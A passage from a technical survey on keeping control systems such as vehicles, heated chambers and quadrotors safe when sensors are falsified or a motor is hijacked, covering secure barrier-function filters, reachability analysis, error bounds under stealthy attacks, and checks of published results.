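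- If the system is only s-sparse observable, the number of plausible states is finite. Any p − s sensors fit at most one state, and there are finitely many ways to choose them.
- If the system is not even s-sparse observable, an attack can leave infinitely many plausible states. A vehicle with one position sensor and one speed sensor is an example for s = 1. If the position sensor may be false, the vehicle could have started anywhere.

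The parked vehicle with two position sensors is 1-sparse but not 2-sparse observable, so it can have two plausible positions. If every set of s sensors counts as a fault pattern, the fault-tolerant CBF's requirement about any two patterns amounts to 2s-sparse observability. Tan and his coauthors call an attack severe when the system is not 2s-sparse observable. Without s-sparse observability, the controller cannot always tell whether there is an attack.

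### Finding the plausible states

Let Y_i be the readings of sensor i over time, after the program has subtracted the known effect of the inputs. If the sensor is honest, they satisfy

Y_i = O_i x(0)

where O_i stacks the rows C_i, C_iA, C_iA² and so on, which convert the starting state into the reading at each step.

A starting state is plausible exactly when it satisfies this equation for at least p − s sensors. The true state does, because at least p − s sensors are honest. Conversely, if some state fits p − s sensors, the attacker could have invented the readings of all the others. The set of plausible starting states is therefore

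the union, over every set Γ of p − s sensors, of {x : O_i x = Y_i for all i in Γ}

The program then runs the model forward from each of these states, using the inputs it has applied, to get the plausible current states.

With five sensors, two of which may be falsified, there are 5!/(3!·2!) = 10 ways to choose the three intact ones. If the system is 2-sparse observable, there are at most ten plausible states, and usually fewer, because many choices mix intact and falsified sensors whose readings contradict each other. The number of choices grows quickly, reaching 38,760 for 20 sensors with six falsified.

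### One command for every plausible state

A designer can sometimes choose the safe set in advance so that the ambiguity does not matter. At least p − 2s sensors agree with both of any two plausible states, so these sensors cannot detect the difference v between them. Suppose that every v that some set of p − 2s sensors cannot detect satisfies

Hv = HAv = … = HA^(n−1)v = 0

where n is the number of state variables. Higher powers of A are combinations of these, so v never affects h. All plausible states then have the same safety margins, now and later, and the controller can pick any one of them and run an ordinary filter. The theorem also requires that h is a CBF, that the system is s-sparse observable and that p is greater than 2s.

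A vehicle moves in a plane and has two sensors for each of its two position coordinates and two for each of its two speeds. An attacker who falsifies one sensor can create doubt about a position, because the two sensors for it disagree and nothing else measures it. The attacker can't create doubt about a speed, because it can be calculated from the correct position readings. The condition therefore holds for a speed limit but not for a limit on position, such as a fence.

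The condition is cautious because it covers every possible attack. Once the vehicle is running, the filter can use the actual readings instead:

minimise |u − u_nom|² subject to h(Ax + Bu) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x) for every plausible state x

Each plausible state adds a few linear constraints, so this is still a QP. If the plausible states include a whole line, the filter also has to check that moving along the line leaves the constraint unchanged. The vehicle stays safe if all the plausible states of the first n steps are in the safe set and the QP has a solution at every later step. The vehicle could spend those first steps parked somewhere safe while it collects readings.

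It is difficult to guarantee that the QP has a solution. For a finite number of plausible states, a solution always exists if the input has no limits and HB has full row rank, which means that the input can raise each safety margin independently of the others. But HB cannot have full row rank if the safe set has two opposite sides, because a push away from one side is a push towards the other.

### Three false sensors out of eight

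Tan and his coauthors simulated the vehicle with eight sensors and required both positions and both speeds to stay between −4 and 4. The vehicle started with all four equal to 1. The attacker falsified one x-position sensor, one x-speed sensor and one y-position sensor to imitate a vehicle that had started with these three values at 2.

There are 56 ways to choose five honest sensors, but the program found only four plausible starting states:

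| | x position | x speed | y position | y speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False y position | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| False x position and speed | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All three false | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The real x position cannot be paired with the false x speed, because the position readings over several steps would contradict that speed. With γ = 0.05, the filter kept both the real vehicle and the imitated one inside the limits, and its commands stayed close to the nominal ones.

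The list is this short only because each false sensor disagrees with a correct sensor of the same quantity. Three pairs of sensors disagree, so if at most three sensors are false, exactly one in each pair must be false. If all eight readings agreed, the controller would have to allow for two false x-position sensors that match each other. Every x position would then be plausible, and no command could satisfy the position constraints for all of them. A filter that strictly allows for any three false sensors would therefore have no solution when there is no attack. The vehicle is only 1-sparse observable, and this successful run does not show that it can tolerate three false sensors in general.

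### A bound in place of the states

Finding the plausible states is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large problem. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this step.

The method first splits the state into parts that evolve independently, the generalised eigenspaces of A. Each sensor that can determine a part gives one value for it, which counts as a vote. If at least N sensors can determine each part, the real value gets at least N − s votes, so the program keeps every value with at least that many. The attacker has only s votes, and each false value needs N − s of them, so the attacker can add at most s/(N − s) false values to each part, rounded down.

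For each side of the safe set, the QP needs only the strictest requirement that any plausible state places on u. This requirement is a sum of contributions from the parts, so the program takes the worst value for each part separately and adds them up. The sum is never less than the true requirement, so a command that satisfies it is safe for every plausible state. The program therefore doesn't have to recover the plausible states themselves, which would require trying every combination of the values it kept. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts.

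The bound can be too strict because it combines the worst value of each part of the state, and no single plausible state may have all of those values. Suppose the state has two parts and the vehicle has four sensors. Two correct sensors give (1, 1) and two falsified ones give (3, 3). Both states are plausible if s = 2, but (3, 1) is not, because it contradicts all four sensors. If the required input equals the first part minus the second, it is zero for both plausible states, yet the bound uses 3 − 1 = 2. A variant of the algorithm checks the combinations for some of the parts, which makes the bound tighter but takes longer.

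Tan and colleagues timed the methods on a laptop, averaging each time over 100 runs. The brute-force search slowed as they added sensors, and the methods that split the state were generally less affected. Recombining the parts took exponentially longer as the number of parts grew, a slowdown the bound avoids.

Another test ran the filters on an unstable system with four state variables and 11 sensors, five of them false. At least nine sensors could determine each part of the state, so the attacker could add only one false value alongside the true one for each part. Brute force has to check 462 possible sets of honest sensors, recombination at most 16 combinations of values, and the bound at most eight values. Without a filter, the nominal controller took the system out of the safe set. All three filters kept it inside. The two exact filters produced the same path. The filter with the bound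 stayed further from the edge and changed the commands by a comparable but larger amount.

### Noise, and a vehicle that steers

With noise, even sensors that haven't been falsified no longer agree exactly. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) assumes a limit on the noise. Each plausible point then becomes a small region, and the paper tightens each constraint so that it holds throughout that region.

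Tan and colleagues tested this filter on a quadrotor that had to stay inside a square 6 m on each side. Its autopilot handles the tilting, so a linear model of position and speed is enough. The filter received two readings of position and two of speed along each axis, eight in total, and one of them could be false. The attacker froze an x-position reading, scaled it down, shifted it by 1.5 m, or added random noise. With an ordinary filter, the drone left the square in every case except the noise attack. After the secure filter was switched on, the drone returned and stayed inside. However, the second set of readings in these flights was an exact copy of the first, so the unattacked readings matched perfectly, whereas readings from two separate sensors would not.

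If the QP has no solution, the drone switches to a zero-speed command. This is a reasonable fallback for a fence, because stopping at any plausible position inside it keeps the drone inside.

*Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to nonlinear machines, where the program needs a separate way to estimate the state from each possible set of honest sensors. The example is a steered vehicle with five sensors, which measure its two position coordinates, its distance and direction from a fixed point, and its heading. The attacker falsifies both coordinates, so the program has to consider ten possible sets of three honest sensors. A remote controller receives only the false coordinates. Without the secure filter, the vehicle left the band it was meant to stay in while those coordinates showed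 a normal run. With the filter, it stayed inside.

Three sensors are enough here only if the vehicle keeps moving and doesn't always drive parallel to one of the coordinate axes. If it stopped, which is what protects the drone, its controller would be unable to work out the vehicle's state.

The theorem guarantees that the quadratic program always has a solution if the system is 2s-sparse observable. If the system is only s-sparse observable, safety depends on finding a solution at every step, which is hard to check in advance. Some attacks leave the machine at risk whatever the controller does.

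### Between two walls

Suppose a car drives at constant speed up an alley 14 m wide that ends in a wall. Its tightest turn has a radius of 3 m, so it needs 6 m of width to make a U-turn. Two sensors measure its distance from the left wall. They read 4 m and 10 m, and one of them may be false.

The car is now just over 3 m from the end and has to turn at once. If it is 4 m from the left wall, a left turn hits that wall, but there are 10 m of room on the right. If it is 10 m from the left wall, only a left turn is safe. Both positions are in the viability kernel, since a controller with the true position could save the car. But without the true position, any command leads to a crash in one of the two cases.

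Ordinary HJ reachability does not detect this conflict. Its equation chooses the best command separately at each state, so V can be positive at two states even when no single command is safe for both. A QP with constraints for both positions could not save the car either, but the controller would find that the QP has no solution.

*Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (Yang and Ozay, 2021) gives a small example of the same problem with six states and two commands. With perfect information, a controller can keep the system safe when it starts in any of states 1 to 4, but states 3 and 4 need opposite commands. With imperfect readings, one controller is safe starting from states 1, 2 and 3, and another from 1, 2 and 4, but none is safe from all four, so there is no single largest safe set to compute. In the alley,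 the rules "turn right" and "turn left" likewise keep the vehicle safe from different starting positions.

A falsified reading is therefore more than another disturbance. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) points out that removing the assumption of a known state changes the structure of the game, and leaves the new game to future work. The paper analyses fixed controllers instead. If the controller always applies u = π(x + e), the error e can be treated as part of the disturbance, and ordinary HJ reachability finds the states from which this controller stays safe. That would work for the braking car's 5 m error, but the method needs a bound on e, and e is unbounded if the sensor can report any value.

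*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) computes the safe set over the controller's estimate of the state and the estimate's covariance, which describes how uncertain the estimate is in each direction. It treats the effect of new readings on the estimate as a bounded disturbance. In 2,000 simulated flights past an obstacle, a quadrotor crashed in 70.8% when its safety filter applied ordinary HJ reachability to the estimate. With the paper's filter, it crashed in 1.55% when the uncertainty margin was smaller and in none when the margin was larger. The safety guarantee assumes Gaussian errors and a correct covariance, and a falsified sensor can violate these assumptions. In the alley, an estimator that gave both sensors equal weight would place the car at 7 m, where it cannot be if one of the two readings is exactly right.

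HJ reachability can solve the alley problem if it treats both plausible positions together. The two possible cars have the same heading and respond to the same commands, so they always stay 6 m apart. A path is safe for both only if it goes no more than 4 m to either side of the starting line. The designer can therefore run the HJ computation for a car in the middle of an alley 8 m wide. Starting 8.2 m before the end, the car can turn 60° right and then 240° left, going no more than 3 m to either side. It has to start the manoeuvre much earlier than it would if its position were known.

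This solution may be overly cautious because it ignores the chance that later readings will expose the false sensor. It also applies only to a gap of 6 m, and the attacker chooses the gap. Covering every gap adds a fourth variable to the grid. In general, the computation must track all the plausible states at once, each with its own variables. The vehicle with eight sensors had four plausible states with four variables each, so its grid would have 16 variables. At 100 points per variable, that is 10³² values.

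## How large a margin covers false readings that raise no alarm

*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* puts no limit on the size of a false reading, only on the number of sensors the attacker controls. If the attacker may control every sensor, the designer needs some other limit. Many control systems already have an anomaly detector, which raises an alarm when the readings differ too much from a model's predictions. An attacker who wants to stay undetected must keep the readings near the predictions, and this limits how far the state estimate can drift from the true state.

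### The residual and the alarm threshold

For a linear machine with x' = Ax + Bu and readings y = Cx, apart from disturbances and noise, a state estimator (or observer) such as the Kalman filter updates its estimate x̂ by

x̂' = Ax̂ + Bu + Kr, with r = y − Cx̂

The residual r is the reading minus the prediction, and the gain K determines how strongly the estimator corrects itself. The detector raises an alarm when |r| exceeds a threshold ν.

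Suppose a heated chamber is x °C warmer than its surroundings and follows x' = −0.5x + u + w, with time in minutes. Here u is the heating and w is a disturbance of at most 1 °C per minute. The thermometer's own error n is at most 0.5 °C, and K is 1. In normal operation the estimation error e = x − x̂ follows

e' = −1.5e + w − n

Once any starting error has decayed, e cannot exceed (1 + 0.5)/1.5 = 1 °C. The residual is e + n, so it never exceeds 1.5 °C, and a threshold of 1.5 °C causes no false alarms.

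If an attacker replaces the readings, r can take any value up to the threshold, whatever the true temperature is:

e' = −0.5e + w − r

The error can now reach (1 + 1.5)/0.5 = 5 °C. It is five times as large mainly because the readings no longer correct the estimate. Without a threshold, both r and the error could grow without limit.

### The peak bound

*Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation to linear machines with any number of state variables. It assumes bounded disturbances and noise. The attacker knows the current estimate and may replace every reading, but must keep |r| ≤ ν. The bound on the estimation error does not depend on the attacker's strategy, so a designer can compute it before the machine runs.

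The calculation uses peak-to-peak norms. Such a norm is the largest output a system can produce from an input that never exceeds 1. With one input and one output, it is the area under the absolute value of the system's response to a brief unit kick. In the chamber, a kick to the error decays as e^(−0.5t) under attack, which gives an area of 2. In general,

error under attack ≤ G_d D + G_a ν

where D is the largest disturbance, G_d is the norm from the disturbance to the error, and G_a is the norm from the false residual to the error. For the chamber this is 2 × 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 5 again.

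The paper's numerical example has two state variables, a sensor for each, disturbances and noise of up to 0.5, and a Kalman filter as the estimator. In normal operation, neither variable's estimation error exceeds 1.22. Under attack, G_d is 9.97, G_a is 8.36, and the lowest threshold that rules out false alarms is 1.72. The error bound is therefore 19.37, about 16 times the normal limit of 1.22.

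The margin almost always has to increase. Stafström and colleagues prove that the bound under attack is never smaller than the normal one if the alarm threshold rules out false alarms, and that the two are equal only under a condition that rarely holds in practice. This is because an attacker can combine the largest permitted residual with the most harmful direction, which ordinary disturbances seldom do.

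The bound can be loose because it adds the worst effect of the disturbance to the worst effect of the false readings, even when the two fall on different state variables. Stafström and colleagues compared the bound with the true worst case for 1,000 random stable systems. It was at most 7% too high for 90% of them, and the largest error was 44%. In the two-variable example, both effects are largest for the first variable, so the bound is exact apart from rounding.

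### Machines without a bound

The bound exists only if the machine is stable, which here means that an estimation error shrinks to zero even if the estimator makes no corrections. Under attack, the corrections contain no information about the true state, so in an unstable machine the error can grow without limit and raise no alarm. Feedback from the estimate does not prevent this, because the same command enters both the machine and the model and cancels out of the error.

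Stafström and colleagues suggest stabilising such a machine with a local controller that has access to the true state. That controller needs sensors the attacker cannot reach.

The position of most vehicles also fails the condition. Position is the integral of speed, so an error in it neither grows nor shrinks by itself, and false corrections add up. Suppose a robot has an exact measurement of its speed and estimates its position with a gain of 1 per second and an alarm threshold of 0.5 m. The undetected error can grow by 0.5 m every second, so after ten seconds it can reach the 5 m allowed for in the braking car example. The designer can still guarantee safety for a limited time, or until a trustworthy position fix resets the error.

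### From an error bound to a tightened barrier

Agrawal and Panagou (2022), in *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions*, show how a filter can use an error bound M. If L is the Lipschitz constant of h, the true h(x) is at least h(x̂) − LM. The filter therefore only has to keep H = h(x̂) − LM from becoming negative. Their observer-robust CBF condition is

∇h(x̂)·x̂' ≥ −α(h(x̂) − LM) + LM'

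Here x̂' includes the correction Kr, which the filter can calculate, and M' is the rate at which the bound changes. The condition makes H' ≥ −α(H), so H stays non-negative for the same reason an ordinary barrier function does. The condition is linear in u, so the filter is still a QP.

Suppose the chamber has to stay between 30 and 50 °C above its surroundings. The barriers are x − 30 and 50 − x, both with L = 1. With the normal error bound of 1 °C, the estimate would have to stay between 31 and 49 °C, which is 90% of the safe range. The attack bound of 5 °C narrows this to 35 to 45 °C, or half the safe range. The filter enforces the narrower limits all the time, because an undetected attack could be under way at any moment.

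A smaller gain makes the estimator less sensitive to false readings. In the table, the threshold for each gain is the lowest value that rules out false alarms.

| Gain K | Normal error bound | Error bound under attack | Range that covers an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 °C | 5.0 °C | 35.0 to 45.0 °C |
| 0.2 | 1.6 °C | 2.8 °C | 32.8 to 47.2 °C |
| 0 | 2.0 °C | 2.0 °C | 32.0 to 48.0 °C |

A gain of zero leaves the largest guaranteed range, even though the estimator then ignores the thermometer and relies entirely on the model. In the two-variable example, a gain of zero would also cut the bound under attack from 19.37 to 4.99. But if the model is wrong, no measurement corrects the estimate, so a true disturbance of 2 °C per minute instead of 1 could push the chamber's error to 4 °C.

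Stafström and colleagues propose an observer design that balances the attack bound against the normal bound, with a weight the designer can choose. On 100 random systems, this design brought the two bounds closer together than a Kalman filter did, but its normal bound was usually larger than the filter's.

False readings can lead a barrier filter to accept unsafe commands. In a simulation of the two-variable system, a filter with M = 1.22 kept the system safe in normal operation but not under attack, while one with M = 19.37 kept it safe in both. The second result does not quite test Agrawal and Panagou's theorem, because the simulated filter leaves out the correction Kr and the system starts with h = 2, far outside the tightened set.

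The margin LM in that example is also larger than it needs to be. The barrier is h = −x₁ − x₂, so L is 2 when M bounds each component, and the margin is 38.7. But the error in x₂ cannot exceed about 1.5 even under attack, so a margin of 21 would be enough. *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) avoids some of this excess by bounding the errors in the quantities the barrier condition uses. The bound only has to cover errors that make the machine look safer than it is.

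Actuator limits increase the margin needed. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) handles them by simulating a backup manoeuvre from the estimated state and keeping a tube around the predicted path safe. Under the paper's general formula, the tube's width grows exponentially with time, so a long manoeuvre can need a much larger margin than the current estimation error suggests.

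### When the error changes which command is safe

The heater pushes the temperature in the same direction whatever the estimation error, but in the crate example an error could change which way the vehicle steered.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, deal with this for systems that estimate their state directly from a measurement such as a camera image. If the error is at most ε, their condition is

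∇h·f(x̂) + ∇h·g(x̂)u − ε(L_f + L_α + L_g|u|) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

The constants L_f, L_α and L_g limit how fast ∇h·f, α(h) and ∇h·g change with the state. The margin includes a term with |u| because a mistake about the direction of a push does more harm when the push is strong. This term also turns the QP into a slightly harder convex problem. If ε is too large, there may be no command that satisfies the condition. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, combined the method with backup manoeuvres and tested it on a Segway with a stereo camera.

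Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, add a margin that depends on |∇h·g| instead of the error bound ε, so the designer can build the filter without knowing ε. If inputs are unlimited, the method works with any ordinary CBF. Small errors leave the machine in the original safe set, but larger ones can push it into an enlarged set that includes unsafe states. The designer still needs ε to know which case applies, and an attack can make ε many times larger than normal.

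HJ reachability can also use an error bound. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) computes the ordinary value function V and accepts a command only if V stays non-negative at the next step for every state within the bound. Otherwise, the filter chooses the command with the best worst case. The bound comes from software that checks how far a limited change to the sensor data can move a neural network's estimate. In simulation, the filter kept a taxiing aircraft on the runway while it steered by altered camera images. The proof requires a single input and, near the boundary, one direction of control that is safe for all possible states. An obstacle straight ahead, like the crate, breaks the second requirement.

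*A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (2026) likewise looks for one command that satisfies the barrier condition at every possible state. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) compared this method with several others, including two of their own. Their "drift-robust" filter uses the worst possible state to predict how h changes without input, but the estimated state to predict the effect of the command, so it can choose a side on which to pass the obstacle. Their "learned" filter replaces the worst-case search with a neural network. The table gives results for a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables and position errors of up to 0.3 m, over 1,000 flights per filter.

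| Filter | Collisions | Goal not reached in time | Time per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBF | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Robust CBF, small margin | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
| Robust CBF, large margin | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| One command for all states | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Drift-robust | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The errors in this test were random and constant, and an attacker would choose worse ones. The learned filter has no formal guarantee, and the drift-robust filter has one only when an additional check of the chosen command succeeds.

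### False alarms or a larger margin

A lower threshold reduces how far an attacker can falsify the readings without raising an alarm. With K = 1, the chamber's error bound under attack is 2 + 2ν, so lowering ν from 1.5 to 1 cuts the margin from 5 to 4 °C and widens the range to between 34 and 46 °C. But the detector then sometimes raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. No threshold gets the margin below 2 °C, because the disturbance alone can cause an error that large once the readings are useless.

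The threshold can be lowered somewhat before false alarms become much more common, because ordinary disturbances rarely produce the largest possible residual. In simulations of 1,000 random systems, Stafström and colleagues found that a 25% reduction often added few false alarms. In their two-variable example, this would reduce the bound from 19.37 to about 15.8.

Gaussian noise has no largest value, so every threshold causes some false alarms. The estimation error has no limit either, and *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) bounds it only with a chosen probability. The designer then sets the threshold from an acceptable false-alarm rate, as in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017). A chi-squared detector divides each residual by its normal spread and adds up the squares. With two sensors and a threshold c on this sum, the chance of a false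 alarm at each reading is e^(−c/2). One false alarm in a thousand readings requires c = 13.8, and one in a million requires c = 27.6. At ten readings a second, the lower threshold gives a false alarm every 100 seconds on average, and the higher one every 28 hours. The largest undetected residual grows with the square root of c, so doubling c increases it by only 41%.

*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) proposes changing the alarm threshold at random from one period to the next, so that some periods have few false alarms and others let an attacker falsify readings only slightly without raising an alarm. A margin that has to hold at all times must still allow for the highest threshold.

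*Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (2023) adds a check that each command lies inside an ellipsoid containing every command the controller could issue while the state is safe and the residual is below the threshold. A command outside the ellipsoid is a warning, but one inside does not prove that the machine is safe, because the ellipsoid is larger than the exact set of such commands. The detector of Garg and colleagues instead monitors the barrier's rate of change.

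How low the threshold can be also depends on what the machine does after an alarm. If it shuts the chamber down, even one false alarm a day may be too many. But the estimator could instead ignore the thermometer for a few minutes. The largest possible error would then rise from 1 °C to 2 °C after a false alarm, which is well within the margin, and fall from 5 °C towards 2 °C after a real attack.

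## A quadrotor with one hijacked motor

An anomaly detector's margin protects a machine whose readings may be false but whose actuators still follow commands. On a quadrotor with a hijacked motor, the readings are accurate, but one of the four propellers no longer responds to the controller. Garg and colleagues simulated this attack in their 2022 paper on attack recovery.

As with the car's brakes, the designer knows which inputs are secure (u_s) and which are vulnerable (u_v), and an attacker can set u_v to any value within its limits. The designer also knows the longest time T an attack can last and the shortest gap between attacks, but not when an attack will begin. A disturbance of size at most D acts on the machine throughout.

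### Preparing for an attack that never ends

In 2021, Garg and colleagues had made no use of such time limits. They looked for a safe set that the secure inputs could protect even if the attack were permanent. At every point on its boundary, the set has to satisfy

R(x) = min over u_v, max over u_s of ∇h·F(x, u_v, u_s) ≥ LD

where L is the Lipschitz constant of h, so that LD covers the disturbance.

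The boundary has infinitely many points, so a computer can check only some of them. Suppose every boundary point lies within a distance r of a checked one, and R changes by at most L_R per unit of distance. Then R at any boundary point is at most L_R·r lower than at the nearest checked point. If R ≥ LD + L_R·r at every checked point, then R ≥ LD on the whole boundary. Checking more points makes r smaller and the condition easier to meet.

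If a point fails, the algorithm narrows the range of the vulnerable input a little and tries again. If no range is left, it tries more points or a smaller set, h ≥ c. The printed algorithm gives the disturbance margin the wrong sign, so an implementation should follow the theorem. The designer then enforces the narrower range in the actuator itself or in a tamper-proof monitor in front of it. This makes the machine respond more slowly, even when nobody attacks it.

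In the paper's example, three state variables must stay inside a ball of radius 1, and each of two inputs can range from −20 to 20. After checking 3,062 points, the algorithm left the ball at full size and cut the vulnerable input's limit to 7.5. Simulated attacks with limits of 20 and 15 drove the state out of the ball. The state stayed inside when attacks were kept within 7.5, in tests with two constant signals, a square wave and a sine wave. In the later conference version, Garg and colleagues report that the computation took 0.43 seconds, compared with minutes for a reachable set in three dimensions.

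However, the ball does not satisfy the condition. With the published matrices, the secure input at the boundary point (0.8, 0.6, 0) pushes parallel to the boundary, so it cannot keep the state from moving outwards. The quadrotor's own dynamics carry the state outwards there at a rate of about 0.18, and the attacker can roughly double that. Every smaller ball fails in the same direction, so the algorithm should have rejected them all. The most likely explanation is that the program used too small a value for L_R. The four runs could stay safe even though the ball fails the condition, because an attack can exploit the weak point only if it first brings the state there.

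The number of points needed for a given r grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as the size of an HJ grid does. Garg and colleagues nevertheless present the method as a way around that growth, because the amount of computation depends only on the number of points. A quadrotor has 12 state variables, and covering the boundary of a 12-dimensional ball as densely as in the example would take more than 10¹⁶ points.

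### Limits and filters for stable machines

If the machine is stable without the commands under attack, a designer can restrict those commands even with no secure input to counter them. Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017) do this for linear systems in *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*. They compute an ellipsoid that contains every state the inputs can produce, then look for the loosest input limits that keep the ellipsoid out of the dangerous region. The limits work against any false command, including one the controller issues because of a false sensor reading.

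Their example is a platoon of three vehicles travelling 1 m apart at 60 km/h. A basic cruise controller keeps the platoon stable, and a second controller adds commands based on wireless messages, which an attacker can falsify. The second controller can initially command about 1 m/s² of acceleration or braking, enough for an attack to make two vehicles collide. The safe limits of about 0.2 m/s² prevent the collision, but the vehicles take longer to settle at the right speed and spacing.

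A fixed limit applies equally to brief and sustained commands, although brief ones may do less harm. Escudero, Murguia and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering*, therefore pass commands to the actuators through a dynamic filter that can weaken fast and slow changes by different amounts. Their design method keeps the reachable states inside the safe set while limiting how much the filter distorts ordinary commands. They can also design the filter for an attacker who keeps the process within its normal operating range to avoid being noticed.

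The published example does not show that the filter is needed. Each actuator state z follows z' = −150z + 100u with |u| ≤ 2, so z cannot exceed 1.33, well below the safe limit of 8. The system looks unsafe without the filter only because the ellipsoid is far larger than the set of states an attack can reach. The filter multiplies commands of every frequency by roughly 0.46, which a fixed gain could also do.

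Neither method alone can protect a quadrotor, because a quadrotor falls without active control and limiting a hijacked motor's commands does not keep it in the air.

### An alarm based on the barrier's rate of change

In the 2022 method, Garg and colleagues let an ordinary controller use all the inputs until the safety margin h shrinks suspiciously fast.

The controller can't calculate h' from the model during an attack, because it doesn't know the hijacked input. It can still measure the state, so it compares two successive values of h, a short time τ apart:

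r(t) = [h(x(t)) − h(x(t − τ))]/τ

This is the average rate over the interval. If |h''| never exceeds J, the average differs from the true rate at the end of the interval by at most Jτ/2. The true rate is therefore at least r − Jτ/2, whatever the motors are doing.

A first version of the alarm tests only whether h may be falling at the boundary, which leaves no time to react. The final version watches a strip inside the boundary where h is between 0 and c. If the machine enters the strip at time t₀, the alarm sounds as soon as

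r(t) < −kce^(−k(t−t₀)) + Jτ/2

The first term is the fastest fall the method allows. It starts at kc and shrinks over time. The second term makes the alarm sound early enough to cover the approximation error.

An attack cannot drive the machine out of the safe set without setting off this alarm. As long as the alarm is silent, h' is at least −kce^(−k(t−t₀)). Adding up the largest permitted losses from the moment of entry gives

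h(t) ≥ ce^(−k(t−t₀))

which is always positive. An attack that leaves h above this curve may go undetected, but it has not broken the safety rule.

The alarm can also sound without an attack. A gust or an ordinary landing can lower h faster than the rule allows, and the correction Jτ/2 can trigger the alarm even when h isn't falling. In the simulation, k is 0.1, c is 0.0225 and τ is one millisecond, so the height may fall at most 2.25 mm per second. If J is 9.8 m/s², the acceleration in free fall, the correction is 4.9 mm per second. This is more than the limit, so a quadrotor hovering motionless inside the strip would set off the alarm.

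### The recovery controller

After an alarm, the secure inputs switch to a second QP:

minimise ½|u_s|² + ½ζ² subject to ∇h·(f + g_s u_s) + min over u_v of ∇h·g_v u_v ≥ LD − ζh

Here g_s and g_v describe how strongly the secure and vulnerable inputs act. The minimum over u_v assumes the most harmful vulnerable input at every moment. Since the controller can't detect when the attack stops, it keeps using this QP for the full time T.

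The program chooses the permitted rate of fall, ζ, along with the command. Wherever h is positive, a large enough ζ satisfies the constraint, so a solution exists even for a machine that is about to crash. Safety depends on a separate recovery condition, the max-min inequality from the braking-car section with u_v as the disturbance. It must hold throughout the strip:

max over u_s of min over u_v of ∇h·F(x, u_v, u_s) ≥ LD

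With this condition, and some technical requirements on smoothness, Garg and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe through repeated attacks.

### The simulated flight

The simulated quadrotor has a mass of 4.493 kg, and each motor can produce up to 27.7 N of thrust. It starts 0.2 m above the ground and has to hover at 5 m, with both tilt angles, roll and pitch, within 0.3 rad (17°). The controller gives up control of yaw, the rotation about the vertical axis. Motor 4 is vulnerable to attacks, which last at most 0.934 seconds, with at least 2.238 seconds between them.

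With detection and recovery, the quadrotor stayed near its target height and within its tilt limits. The alarm went off immediately for some attacks, after a delay for others, and not at all for those that did not threaten safety. Without detection, the quadrotor crashed. With a controller based on the 2021 method, which assumes that motor 4 is always under attack, it crashed soon after take-off even though there was no attack.

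In a longer version of the paper, Garg and colleagues write that the height barrier raised the first alarm, at 10 seconds, but this does not fit the published settings. With c = 0.0225, that barrier can raise an alarm only within 4.25 cm of the ground, and the plotted quadrotor was hovering near 5 m, so the height test must have used a different strip.

### A dead motor is easier to handle than a hostile one

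The theorem allows motor 4 to produce any thrust within its limits, but the longer version's equations for the attacked quadrotor leave motor 4 out, which amounts to zero thrust. The quadrotor weighs 44 N, so if it is level, the controller can keep it in the air while it turns slowly by switching off motor 2, on the opposite side, and running the other two at 22 N each. Zero thrust is an ordinary motor failure, which Garg and colleagues distinguish from an attack that can choose any thrust.

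The stated limit is |f| ≤ 27.7 N for each motor, which includes reverse thrust. If an attacker runs motor 4 at −27.7 N, motor 2 must also produce −27.7 N to keep the quadrotor from rolling over. The two motors cancel the full thrust of motors 1 and 3, so the quadrotor falls with no net thrust. Allowing for the model's air drag, it drops 4.0 m in 0.934 seconds and reaches 8.3 m/s. When the attack ends, it needs another 2.1 m to stop at full thrust, so from a height of 5 m it hits the ground.

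If the propellers cannot reverse, the attacker can still tip the quadrotor by running motor 4 at full thrust. If the other motors keep their hovering thrust of 11 N until the alarm sounds, the quadrotor reaches the strip, at a tilt of 0.26 rad, after about 0.35 seconds. Motor 2 can then match motor 4 but not overpower it, so only air resistance can stop the roll. The tilt peaks at about 0.38 rad, well over the limit. The peak would be lower if an ordinary controller had already begun correcting the tilt, but the alarm rule does not require one.

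The barriers also violate the recovery condition, so the theorem does not cover this simulation. In the sign convention used here, the paper's height barrier is h = z − 0.02, where z is the height in metres. Like h = p for the braking car, it leaves out the speed, so if the quadrotor is in the strip and descending, no thrust can make h' non-negative at that moment. The tilt barriers, 0.09 minus the square of each angle, have the same problem.

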